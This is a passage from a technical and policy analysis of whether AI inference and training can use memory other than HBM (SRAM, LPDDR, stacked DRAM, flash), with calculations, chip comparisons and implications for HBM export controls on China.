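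Nvidia's solution was to combine SRAM with HBM. It licensed Groq's technology in a non-exclusive deal in December 2025, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026), and now sells LP30s in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX. Buck described a system in which two LPX racks run the expert layers, while one rack of Rubin GPUs calculates attention and keeps the KV caches in HBM. Two LPX racks have only 256 GB of SRAM, and a trillion weights take up 500 GB even at half a byte each, so some of the weights must be stored elsewhere. They may be in DDR5, of which each LPX rack has 12 TB, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early*. In August 2026 Nvidia said the LPX was in full production, with the cloud company Nebius as its first adopter.

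Ma and Patterson therefore seem right about serving large numbers of users cheaply, but too pessimistic about speed. Cerebras can run a frontier-sized model without HBM, though Nvidia's system still depends on it.

### DRAM stacked on a processor

DRAM stacked directly on a processor can have connections across the processor's whole surface, whereas data from HBM has to cross the processor's edge. Ma and Patterson distinguish two versions of this stacking. The first puts a small processor into the base die of an ordinary HBM stack, so it still needs HBM. It leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three. The second increases bandwidth by using custom DRAM with denser connections.

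Qualcomm's AI250 uses a custom design. Qualcomm (2026) lists its memory bandwidth as 133 TB/s per card, 18 times the AI200's, with rack capacity unchanged at 38.6 TB. Peddie describes a logic die directly beneath a package of LPDDR. The die does the calculations that need a lot of data but little arithmetic, then sends only the results to the main processor. Qualcomm calls the bandwidth "effective" because most of the data never leaves the stack. The main processor cannot draw on all 133 TB/s for other work, so the design should help decode much more than prefill.

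Qualcomm's *The next frontier in AI inference infrastructure* (2026) argues that moving data now takes more energy than calculating with it. The company estimates that its design delivers six times as much bandwidth per watt as HBM, slightly above the two to five times that Ma and Patterson give for processors placed near memory. Qualcomm based its estimate on competitors' published specifications, and nobody outside the company can test it yet. Qualcomm expects to supply samples of the AI250 in mid-2027 and of its successor, the AI300, in 2028.

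Heat is the main technical problem, since a stack has less surface to cool than the same dies laid side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly, which is acceptable for decode because decode needs little arithmetic. The memory and the processor also have to fit each other exactly, so a designer cannot easily switch DRAM suppliers unless the industry agrees on a standard.

### High-bandwidth flash

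One stack of high-bandwidth flash could hold a trillion weights at half a byte each. The weights don't change while a model runs, so the chip can write them once and read them for months. Ma and Patterson also see a use for the flash in storing data that changes slowly, such as the documents behind a search service or a large code base.

Flash wears out after a limited number of writes, and a model adds to its KV cache with every token. The 70-billion-weight model from the previous section stores about 164 KB of cache per token. A chip that processes 10,000 tokens a second, most of them in prompts, would write 1.6 GB every second and overwrite a 512 GB stack of flash about every five minutes. Ordinary flash typically lasts for 3,000 rewrites, so it would wear out in 11 days. Flash that lasts for 100,000 rewrites would wear out in about a year.

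The delay at the start of each read is a smaller problem. During a five-microsecond delay, the stack could have delivered 8 MB. Software can hide the delay when it knows which weights it will need next, as in a model that uses all its weights in a fixed order. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts depends on the token, so the software learns which experts it needs only just before it needs their weights.

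The flash maker SanDisk proposed the technology, and SK Hynix later joined its development. In August 2025, SanDisk aimed to have samples in the second half of 2026 and expected the first inference devices with the technology in early 2027. A chip could in principle avoid HBM altogether by combining flash for the weights with LPDDR for the caches. It would read the weights quickly, but LPDDR's speed would still limit it in long conversations.

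### Splitting prefill and decode between chips

An operator doesn't have to choose one memory for all of inference, because prefill and decode can run on different chips. The process goes like this:

1. A scheduler sends the user's prompt to a chip in the prefill pool.
2. That chip runs the whole prompt through the model, which produces the KV cache and the first token of the answer.
3. The chip sends the cache over the network to a chip in the decode pool. With the method in AWS's *Disaggregated Prefill and Decode for HyperPod inference*, the data goes directly from one chip's memory to the other's.
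4. The decode chip adds the user to its current batch and writes the rest of the answer, while the prefill chip starts on another prompt.

The split helps even when both pools use the same chips. AWS explains that a long prompt on a shared GPU can delay answers for everyone else using it.

Ordinary data-centre networking is fast enough for a slow prefill chip to send its cache to a fast chip. For the 70-billion-weight model, a 10,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 1.6 GB. A processor running at 1 PFLOPS needs at least 1.4 seconds to compute that cache, and a 50 GB/s network link can carry it in 0.03 seconds. Averaged over time, each prefill chip needs to send just over 1 GB/s. The software can also send each layer's part of the cache while the chip works on the next layer. AWS (2026) and Nvidia both support software for such transfers.

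Running prefill and decode on separate pools of chips has drawbacks. Each pool needs a full copy of the weights, and the operator has to guess the right balance between the pools. If users start sending longer prompts, the decode chips may sit idle while the prefill chips fall behind.

In March 2026 Amazon (2026) announced a service that would use its own Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras wafers for decode, to launch within a couple of months. Cerebras expects the combination to produce five times as many high-speed tokens. Trainium uses HBM, so the service would use HBM for prefill, the stage that needs its bandwidth least. A country short of HBM would instead use LPDDR or GDDR for prefill and HBM for decode, as Huawei intends with its 950PR and 950DT.

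Nvidia's LPX system divides decode as well, a technique that Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, call attention-FFN disaggregation. For each layer of the model, a GPU calculates attention and sends the intermediate result to the LP30s, which run the experts and send their result back. This is far more demanding than transferring a cache once. In a model with 80 layers, each token requires 160 transfers between the two kinds of chip. At 1,000 tokens a second, each transfer and its calculation would have to finish in about six microseconds, unless the system can produce several tokens per pass.

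### Spreading a model over many slow chips

The bandwidth of separate chips adds up if each chip reads a different part of the model at the same time. To arrange this, an operator cuts every table of weights into slices and gives each chip one slice. For each token, every chip multiplies by its slice, then the chips exchange their partial results and add them before moving on. This exchange usually happens twice per layer.

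Twelve Crescent Island cards, each with 684 GB/s of memory bandwidth, would together have 8.2 TB/s, about the same as one B300. They could read the 70 GB of weights in 8.5 milliseconds. Assuming each exchange takes 10 microseconds, the 160 exchanges would add 1.6 milliseconds, and a single user would get about 99 tokens a second. With 120 cards, the reading time would fall to 0.85 milliseconds, but the exchanges would still take 1.6 milliseconds. The user would get about 410 tokens a second, only about four times the speed with ten times as many cards.

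The cards exchange more data as the number of users grows. For one user, each exchange is about 16 KB in a model of this size. With 300 users, the exchanges in each step total nearly 0.8 GB. Crescent Island connects through a PCIe Gen5 slot, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction, so these exchanges would take at least 12 milliseconds, and the cards would spend longer communicating than reading weights. Over the 2 TB/s links that Huawei claims for its Ascend 950 chips, they would take less than a millisecond. An operator using slow memory therefore needs fast links between chips to compensate.

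Twelve cards at 350 watts each draw 4,200 watts, compared with up to 1,400 for one B300. But together they have up to 5.8 TB of memory, enough for a model many times larger or for many caches.

The alternative is to give each chip a few complete layers and pass every token from one chip to the next. This needs only one transfer between neighbouring chips, so cheaper links are enough. With enough users to keep every chip busy, total output rises with the number of chips. A single user gains no speed, because only one chip at a time works on that user's token. Cerebras can divide Kimi K2.6 between wafers this way because each wafer reads its memory so quickly. Reading all 500 GB of weights in sequence would take 24 microseconds, and the model needs only a fraction of them per token. At 981 tokens a second, each token takes about a millisecond, so something other than memory bandwidth must be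 limiting the speed.

### Speed and cost on the same model

The clearest public comparison is for the model Kimi K2.6. In May 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras running it at 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud service, which used GPUs. That implies about 146 tokens a second for the GPU service. Cerebras's other figures imply about 43 for the median provider. Cerebras took 5.6 seconds to complete a request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, compared with 163.7 seconds for the model developer's own service.

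These figures measure the speed one user sees. GPU operators usually run large batches, which slow each user down but spread the cost over more users, and they could offer faster service at a higher price. Cerebras also used speculative decoding, in which a faster method generates several draft tokens and the full model checks them together. Cerebras did not publish its system's total output or cost per token, so the test cannot show whether the substitution penalty is above or below 1.

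Nvidia reported that the LPX ran Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model, at 3,400 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context. That was four times as fast as the nearest alternative. According to 3DTested, Nvidia also claims 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its previous generation on trillion-weight models, at a target price of $45 per million tokens. The claimed gain combines the effects of SRAM and a newer GPU, and the system includes a full rack of HBM.

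Buck listed offline jobs, recommendation systems, ordinary chatbots and reasoning chatbots as the volume market, and said that the LPX will not add value to all of those. The Rubin rack can serve them on its own. This suggests that Nvidia regards HBM as the cheaper choice for much of inference, and SRAM as worth paying extra for when speed matters. A country looking for a cheap way around HBM controls would want SRAM to be the cheaper choice.

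LPDDR is the more likely candidate for cheap inference, but there is less evidence for it. No public measurement seems to compare the AI200 or Crescent Island with an HBM system on the same model. Qualcomm advertises up to eight times as many tokens per watt as GPU systems, but this is its own estimate for stacked designs it has not yet shipped. Peddie reports that Rambus, a memory-chip company, thinks GDDR and DDR are often good enough for inference and cost less. Rambus sells components for LPDDR server modules, so it has a financial interest in the question.

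### Suppliers and the 2026 memory shortage

A substitute weakens HBM controls only if the restricted country can obtain it. SRAM doesn't require a memory maker, but it uses up capacity at the most advanced processor factories. TSMC makes Cerebras's wafers, while a Chinese company would have to rely on SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. A wafer that stores 44 GB could instead have provided dozens of AI processors. China is short of advanced processors too, so using SRAM to ease its memory shortage would worsen its processor shortage.

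Custom stacked DRAM can replace HBM but requires many of the same manufacturing skills, and a few firms, such as BESI in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, dominate the most advanced bonding tools. More firms can supply the DRAM itself. Qualcomm lists Micron, SK Hynix's American arm and Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese DRAM maker, among the supporters of its data-centre plans, though it doesn't say which of them will supply the AI250. Stacked flash could come from YMTC, China's main flash maker, which already bonds flash wafers to separately made logic wafers in its ordinary products.

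LPDDR and GDDR are made from the same kind of wafers as HBM, mostly by the same three companies. Most buyers who switch to LPDDR or GDDR would therefore still depend largely on those companies. China is the exception because CXMT makes LPDDR5X domestically.

HBM and other DRAM are made from the same supply of wafers, which also explains why the HBM shortage spread to other memory. HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so each bit of HBM that a factory adds displaces three or four bits of other memory. Ma and Patterson note that prices of all memory and storage surged in 2026, and Peddie describes HBM demand as putting pressure on the rest of the DRAM market. Accelerators that use LPDDR also add to the demand for DRAM. The 38.6 TB in one AI200 rack would be enough for about 3,200 phones with 12 GB each.

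LPDDR takes only a quarter to a third as many wafers as HBM for the same capacity, but matching HBM's bandwidth takes more capacity. With the LPDDR5 modules in Ma and Patterson's comparison, matching one HBM4 stack takes nearly 11 times the capacity, and so about three times as many wafers. The AI200 gets more bandwidth from each gigabyte, so it needs only about 3.5 times the capacity of HBM4 and roughly the same number of wafers. With HBM and conventional DRAM at nearly the same price per gigabyte in mid-2026, the AI200's memory would still cost about 3.5 times as much as HBM4 for the same bandwidth.

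CXMT's position is different because it loses so much of its HBM to defects. If 25% of its HBM3E is usable, against around 70% at SK Hynix, it needs roughly 8 to 11 times as many wafers per usable bit for HBM as for LPDDR. With a design like the AI200's, CXMT would then get two to three times as much total bandwidth from a wafer of LPDDR as from a wafer of HBM. That assumes normal yields on its LPDDR and a Chinese processor with room to connect that many memory chips. The advantage would shrink as CXMT's HBM yields improved.

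## Training frontier models without HBM

Nearly all large training runs use chips with HBM, although most of the arithmetic in pretraining needs little memory bandwidth. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a matrix multiplication has to be to keep an Nvidia H100 busy. With one-byte numbers, the H100 can do about 299 multiply-and-add steps in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its HBM. Multiplying two square matrices involves that many steps per byte moved once each side is about 896 numbers long. The same formula gives a side of about 938 for Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which has slower memory but also a slower processor.

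Large models far exceed this. The largest tables in each layer of Jais 2 70B, an Arabic and English model with 70 billion weights, measure 7,168 by 57,344, according to *Jais 2* (2026). With tables that size, an H100 whose memory ran at a tenth of its real speed would need to process only about 5,600 tokens at a time to keep its processor busy, and a pretraining batch contains millions.

If pretraining consisted only of such multiplications, designers could use LPDDR and save the cost of HBM. But some other steps depend on memory bandwidth, and a model takes up far more memory in training than in use. If the model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, designers also have to split it across several chips, which then exchange data over links slower than the memory.

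### Steps that wait for memory

In each training step, the chips first run a batch of text through the model. They then work backwards to calculate each weight's gradient, which indicates how to change that weight to reduce the error, and finally they adjust the weights. Matrix multiplication dominates the first two stages, but smaller operations come between the multiplications. Normalization, for example, rescales the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. The chip reads each number from memory, does a few operations on it and writes it back. Larger batches don't increase the amount of computation per number read, because every extra token adds its own numbers.

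*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion weights that uses about 760 million of them per token, on AMD's MI300X, a chip with 192 GB of HBM. HBM speed limited normalization, attention over short passages, and the simple functions inside each layer. The arithmetic in attention grows with the square of the passage's length, while the data grows only in proportion to the length, so the processor's speed becomes the limit in long passages. This change tends to happen at around 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and most of ZAYA1's pretraining used passages of 4,096. With slower memory and the same processor, it would happen at longer passages.

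Matrix multiplication still took most of the time. The developers also reduced the memory-bound part by fusing operations, which means writing one program that does several steps each time it fetches a number. Suppose memory-bound steps then take a fifth of the training time on an HBM chip. If the memory were 2.5 times slower, as the 950PR's is compared with the 950DT's, training would take 30% longer. If it were ten times slower, training would take 2.8 times as long, even if the matrix multiplications didn't slow down.

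The final stage, adjusting the weights, does the least arithmetic per byte moved. AdamW, a widely used optimizer (the algorithm that makes the adjustments), keeps a precise four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte running averages. For each weight, the chip reads these three values and the gradient, does about a dozen operations and writes the updated values back, moving about 28 bytes.

But the chips run the optimizer update only once per batch. If 125 Ascend 950PRs trained a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights, 50 billion of them used per token, each update would take about 0.14 seconds. With batches of 16 million tokens, the size used for most of ZAYA1's pretraining, the arithmetic for each batch would take at least 77 seconds if each chip ran at 0.5 PFLOPS on two-byte numbers. Adding chips shortens both times by the same proportion, provided each chip updates only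 its own share of the weights. So optimizer updates are strongly memory-bound but too rare to justify HBM.

Small batches per expert are a more serious problem. ZAYA1 sends each token to one of 16 experts, so a passage of 4,096 tokens gives each expert an average of 256. By the roofline rule, the 950PR would need 400 to 450 tokens per expert to keep its processor fully busy on experts the size of ZAYA1's, so it would have to process two passages at once. The MI300X's large memory let Anthony and colleagues process five at once, or 1,280 tokens per expert. The bandwidth a chip needs in training therefore depends partly on how many passages fit in its memory.

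### How much memory a trillion weights need

A chip that only runs a model can store each weight in one byte or less. Training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages based on the gradient. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 TB. The chips also have to store activations, the intermediate results used to compute the gradients.

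The table shows how many chips are needed to hold 16 TB and how long they would take to move the 28 TB of data in one AdamW update. It covers only memory; several of these chips are built for inference and may not suit training in other ways.

| Chip | Memory | Chips to hold 16 TB | Time for one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR | 21 | 0.18 s |
| Intel Crescent Island | 480 GB LPDDR5X | 34 | 1.2 s |
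| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM4 | 56 | 0.02 s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB, perhaps closer to LPDDR | 125 | 0.14 s |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 167 | 0.09 s |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB SRAM | 364 | a few millionths of a second |
| Groq LP30 | 0.512 GB SRAM | 31,250 | a few millionths of a second |

The LPDDR cards need the fewest chips to hold a large model, so capacity is a reason to prefer HBM to GDDR or SRAM, but not to LPDDR. A country that can make LPDDR chips with enough bandwidth could fit a large model in memory more easily than one relying on HBM.

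The choice of optimizer also affects how much memory training needs. ZAYA1's developers trained most of its weights with Muon, which keeps one running average per weight instead of two. That reduces the total to 12 bytes per weight, or 94 of the 950PRs instead of 125. Muon does more arithmetic in exchange, which suits a chip with little memory. Storing the numbers in fewer bits reduces memory use further.

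### Dividing the model among chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide a training run, each with its own traffic between chips.

| Method | What the chips divide | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch of text; each chip or group has a copy of the model | Gradients for every weight, once per batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Each table of weights | Partial results, in every layer |
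| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | Each token's intermediate result, wherever one group's layers end |
| Expert parallelism | The experts | Each token's intermediate result, in nearly every layer |

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide training among chips, but each chip must hold all the weights and gradients. ZAYA1's developers could use it alone for most of pretraining because each chip's 192 GB of memory was enough. They divided only the optimizer's data among the chips. They advise using other methods only when HBM capacity runs out.

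The MI300X's links help explain that advice. Two chips in the same server can exchange data at only 64 GB/s, though each chip gets about 450 GB/s when all eight communicate at once. Each chip's connection to other servers carries 50 GB/s. The RTX PRO 6000 connects through a PCIe slot at about 64 GB/s in each direction, so 167 of those cards would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

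Memory is usually much faster than the links between servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas imply that when chips divide a large multiplication along all its dimensions, they receive about two-thirds as much data over links as they move through memory. Even Crescent Island's 684 GB/s of memory bandwidth is more than 13 times the speed of the MI300X's connection to other servers. The links may therefore limit a very large run before LPDDR does.

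Suppose a developer trains the trillion-weight model on 10,000 950PRs, which hold 80 copies of it. The arithmetic for each batch takes at least 0.96 seconds. Each chip must also receive about 32 GB of gradients, which would take 0.64 seconds at 50 GB/s, though software can overlap much of the transfer with the arithmetic. With 20,000 chips, the arithmetic would take 0.48 seconds but the transfer would still take 0.64, so the links would limit training speed and faster memory wouldn't help. Over the 2 TB/s links that Huawei claims for these chips, the transfer would take a few hundredths of a second.

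Slow memory does more damage in pipeline parallelism. To keep every group of chips occupied, the software cuts the batch into microbatches and sends them through the layers one after another. The later groups wait at the start and the earlier ones at the end. With a simple schedule, the idle share of the time is:

idle share = (groups − 1) ÷ (groups − 1 + microbatches)

More microbatches mean less waiting, but the chips have to read the weights and gradients again for each one. In the 10,000-chip example, reading them takes a 950PR about 0.03 seconds per microbatch, so memory becomes the limit above 32 microbatches. With 32 microbatches and 16 groups in each copy of the model, the chips are idle 32% of the time. With the 950DT's faster memory, the developer could use 80 microbatches and cut the idle time to 16%. Training on the 950PR would therefore take about 24% longer than on the 950DT.

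A more complicated schedule removes the idle time but needs about twice as much memory as a standard alternative. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the extra memory negligible where memory is abundant. This probably holds for LPDDR chips, but less so for GDDR and SRAM chips, which already need more splitting.

The same theory gives an upper limit for training on HBM chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs with 2024 technology and found that processors would begin to spend much more time waiting for data in runs above about 10^28 operations, about a hundred times the largest run at the time. At about 10^31 operations, delays alone would make the run impossible. Larger batches would raise these limits, but beyond a certain batch size, extra tokens improve the gradients very little. Slower memory would presumably lower the first limit somewhat, though they did not simulate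 this.

### The largest run without HBM

Jais 2 70B appears to be the largest publicly documented model pretrained without HBM. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras and the company Inception trained it on about 2.2 trillion tokens, using up to 64 Cerebras CS-2 systems, each built around one wafer-sized chip. Assuming six operations per weight per token, pretraining took about 9 × 10^23 operations, roughly a hundredth as many as the largest run known in late 2024.

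Each CS-2 has only 40 GB of SRAM, according to *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025). At 16 bytes per weight, the model would fill the SRAM of 28 CS-2s before counting activations. Cerebras avoids dividing the model among wafers by storing all its weights, gradients and optimizer data in a separate memory system, MemoryX. MemoryX sends one layer's weights at a time to all the wafers, and each wafer applies them to its own share of the text. The network linking the wafers to MemoryX adds up their gradients and delivers the total, which MemoryX uses to update the weights.

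This works because each time a wafer receives a weight, it applies it to a huge number of tokens. In the later part of pretraining, the batch had 1,920 passages of 8,192 tokens, or about 246,000 tokens per wafer. If a wafer can process all its tokens at once, it needs to receive weights at only about 250 GB/s to sustain its advertised peak of 62.5 PFLOPS. That is less than the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's L4, a modest inference card. If the activations don't fit and the wafer has to process its tokens in smaller groups, the required bandwidth rises in proportion to the number of groups.

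A cluster of 64 systems was close to 64 times as fast as one system, so it lost little time to communication. This speedup doesn't measure how busy each wafer was.

Jais 2 shows that a model can be kept in slow memory during pretraining if a small, fast memory holds the data in use. This doesn't give China an easy way around HBM controls, because TSMC makes the wafers used in pretraining. The last stage of training, which used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, still relied on HBM because it ran on Nvidia A100 and H100 chips.

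### Why reinforcement learning needs more bandwidth

Reinforcement learning increases the memory bandwidth that training needs because the model generates its rollouts by decode, one token at a time. Developers seldom publish what share of their training compute goes to rollouts, but counting operations gives a rough estimate. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns once from every rollout, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

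Generating rollouts takes up a much larger share of the chips' time than of their computation. If the chips run at 5% of peak speed in decode and 40% while learning, rollouts take up 73% of the time. With memory 2.5 times slower, decode would take 2.5 times as long, and reinforcement learning as a whole would take 2.1 times as long. If reinforcement learning takes up half of a developer's training time, training as a whole would take about 1.5 times as long. Developers often discard some of the rollouts, which would further raise the share of time spent generating them.

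On the other hand, no user is waiting for a rollout, so the developer cares mostly about total output. A larger memory can increase that output by letting each chip run more rollouts at once. The 70-billion-weight model from earlier has one-byte weights and uses about 164 KB of KV cache per token. When its rollouts have reached 100,000 tokens, Nvidia's B300, with 288 GB of HBM, has room for 13 of them and could generate about 370 tokens a second in total. Qualcomm's AI200, with 768 GB of LPDDR, has room for 42 and could generate about 410, but each rollout would advance only about a third as fast.

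That slowness matters because reinforcement learning happens in rounds. In the simplest arrangement, the next round can't start until the longest rollout has finished and the model has been updated. The next table gives the minimum time for a rollout of 100,000 tokens when one chip runs the same model and generates nothing else. It ignores the KV cache and the time spent updating the model.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | One rollout | 1,000 rounds |
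|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Crescent Island | 0.684 TB/s | 2.8 hours | 118 days |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 73 minutes | 51 days |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 1.8 TB/s | 65 minutes | 45 days |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 29 minutes | 20 days |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 7.4 TB/s | 16 minutes | 11 days |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 TB/s | 15 minutes | 10 days |

A developer can shorten these times by dividing the model over several chips, if the links between them are fast enough, or by using a mixture-of-experts model. Buying more chips to generate more rollouts at once doesn't shorten them. The developer can also start the next round before the slowest rollouts finish, but the model then learns partly from rollouts by slightly older versions of itself, which can make training less stable.

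Rollouts can also run on different chips from the rest of training. After each round, the chips that do the learning send the updated weights to the chips that generate rollouts. If a trillion one-byte weights were spread over eight 950PRs, each chip would receive 125 GB, which would take 2.5 seconds at 50 GB/s. The rollouts go back as text, at a few bytes per token, so this traffic is tiny compared with the exchanges inside a pretraining cluster. The two groups of chips could be in different cities.

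A developer short of HBM could therefore reserve it for pretraining and learning, and generate rollouts on chips with other memory. At the 5% and 40% speeds assumed above, this would move nearly three-quarters of the reinforcement learning work off HBM chips. It would require more chips, more time or both, depending on the replacement chips' bandwidth.

### Are GDDR and LPDDR unsuitable for leading models?

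In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) considered whether China could use GDDR and LPDDR when it ran out of foreign HBM. They judged both unsuitable for large-scale inference and for leading models that use modern reinforcement learning. They made this claim in a single sentence without a supporting calculation, and the article also argues for strict HBM controls.

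The claim looks too strong for pretraining. Slower memory lengthens some steps and makes pipelines less efficient, but in the examples above, each of those losses is 24% to 30% when memory is 2.5 times slower. The two losses partly overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. A penalty of that size is expensive in a run with tens of thousands of chips, but it is far too small to make the memory unsuitable.

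Whether reinforcement learning is practical without HBM depends on the chip as much as on the type of memory. On Crescent Island, a thousand rounds of long rollouts would take about four months. A developer trying to keep up with rivals could hardly accept that, and the card's PCIe connection limits how much splitting the model across cards would help. On the AI200, which also uses LPDDR, the same rounds would take about 11 days. Patel and colleagues' claim was more reasonable when they made it in September 2025, because the AI200 wasn't available then.

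For HBM controls, it matters more whether a Chinese company can build a chip with as much LPDDR bandwidth as the AI200, which has more than four times the 950PR's. A developer could use such chips for rollouts if it split the model across several of them connected by fast links or let rounds overlap.

No developer seems to have published a large reinforcement learning run with rollouts on LPDDR or GDDR chips. The calculations here also leave out software problems and hardware failures, which become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Hardware failures disrupt training on HBM chips too. For example, Anthony and colleagues traced roughly weekly disruptions in ZAYA1's training to one faulty GPU that was silently corrupting data.

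### DeepSeek's experience with Huawei chips

Patel and colleagues reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Huawei's Ascend chips had HBM at the time, so the delay isn't evidence of what happens when a developer trains without it. If anything, it shows that HBM isn't enough to make a chip good for training.

Software is a plausible cause of the delay, though Patel and colleagues did not give one. Nvidia's customers have had years to write efficient programs for its chips, while DeepSeek had to adapt its own programs to Huawei's chips. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its tools, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the companies' relationship as a trade, since Huawei has no frontier developer of its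 own to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs. Shan and Patel now consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek was still releasing such basic tools in late 2026, which fits the software explanation, but unreliable hardware or slow links could also have caused the delay.

By June 2026, according to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team had used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is the part of training that follows pretraining, and the team adjusted all the model's weights. At 16 bytes per weight, these would take up about 26 TB, or 26 GB per chip. However, post-training usually needs far less computing power than pretraining,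 and Feng (2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*).

Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on Huawei chips. TNW's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* describes V4-Pro as trained with Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a November 2026 STAR Market Daily report, which cited industry sources, that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, presents the plan as a move from inference to full training, which would be odd if DeepSeek had already pretrained V4-Pro on Ascend. Both accounts could be right if DeepSeek used Huawei chips for only part of V4-Pro's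 training.

V5 might test training without HBM, depending on which chip it is trained on. A successful run on the 950DT, which Huawei markets for training, would show that Huawei's own HBM is good enough. A successful run on the 950PR would be better evidence that a developer can pretrain a leading model on memory closer to LPDDR.

### Moonshot's expected delay

The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The estimate followed a US rule in November that restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. If each new model needs a fixed amount of computing power, losing half the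 supply should double the time between models.

But Moonshot would lose whole Nvidia systems, including the processors, links and software as well as the HBM, so its estimate doesn't show how much of the effect comes from memory. HBM may still matter indirectly, because the obvious replacements are Huawei chips, and Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights, in November 2026 but did not. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. At 16 bytes per weight, training GLM-5.5 would require about 48 TB of memory, the capacity of 375 Ascend 950PRs. Z.ai would need many more chips than that to train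 the model in a reasonable time, and more memory would not replace the answers it had hoped to train on.

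## Software methods that reduce the memory a model needs

The examples so far have treated a model's memory needs as fixed, but developers can reduce them by using fewer bytes per weight, reading fewer weights per token, storing fewer bytes for each earlier token, or moving data out of fast memory. Each of these changes saves capacity, bandwidth or both. They weaken HBM controls most when they save the one a substitute memory lacks.

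### Fewer bytes per weight

A model can run on much less precise numbers than it needs in training. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so developers split the weights into small blocks and store a scale factor for each block, which fits the 16 values to the range of weights in that block. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes storing expert weights this way, with one scale factor for every 32 weights, so each weight takes about 0.53 bytes.

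Rounding a finished model this coarsely can make it worse, so DeepSeek also rounds the weights during post-training. The software keeps a precise copy of each weight, runs the model on a rounded version, and applies corrections to the precise copy. This lets the model adapt to the rounding before anyone uses it. DeepSeek found that converting the four-bit weights back to eight bits for the arithmetic loses nothing further.

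The method saves more capacity than bandwidth. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, and its published dimensions imply that about 1.55 trillion belong to experts. At one byte per weight, the model would need 1.6 TB, or 13 Ascend 950PRs. With four-bit experts it needs about 0.87 TB, which fits on seven. Each token uses only 49 billion weights, and about half of those are outside the four-bit experts. For a single user, the data read per token therefore falls by less than a quarter, from 49 GB to about 38 GB. With many users at once, the chips read most of the experts at every step, and the saving in bandwidth approaches the saving in capacity.

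### Fewer weights read per token

V4-Pro uses 3% of its weights for each token. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released its M4 model in December 2026 with 2.74 trillion weights. MiniMax says the model uses 66 billion of them, or 2.4%, for each token. Ma and Patterson observe that mixtures of experts let developers build much larger models for a modest increase in training cost, but that running those models takes more memory and communication.

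This favours large, slow memory when there are few users. Two of Intel's Crescent Island cards, with 960 GB of LPDDR5X between them, could hold V4-Pro's weights. It would take four of Nvidia's B300s, which have less memory per chip. If the two Intel cards split the reading of the weights evenly and communication between them took no time, they could generate about 36 tokens a second for one user. The four B300s have 23 times the bandwidth, but one user could hardly use all of it.

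The advantage disappears as more people use the model at once. V4-Pro sends each token to 6 of 384 experts, so the tokens of 200 users would reach about 96% of the experts if the model spread them evenly. The two cards would need about 0.6 seconds to read those experts' weights at every step, so each user would get fewer than two tokens a second. A mixture of experts therefore makes slow memory good enough for a small group of users, such as a small office, but not for a busy public service.

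Speculative decoding also reduces the weights read per token, because the model checks several draft tokens in one pass. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found that this method raised output several-fold on AMD's chips at a given speed per user, but tended to reduce output in large batches, when the processor has no spare capacity to check drafts.

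### Smaller KV caches

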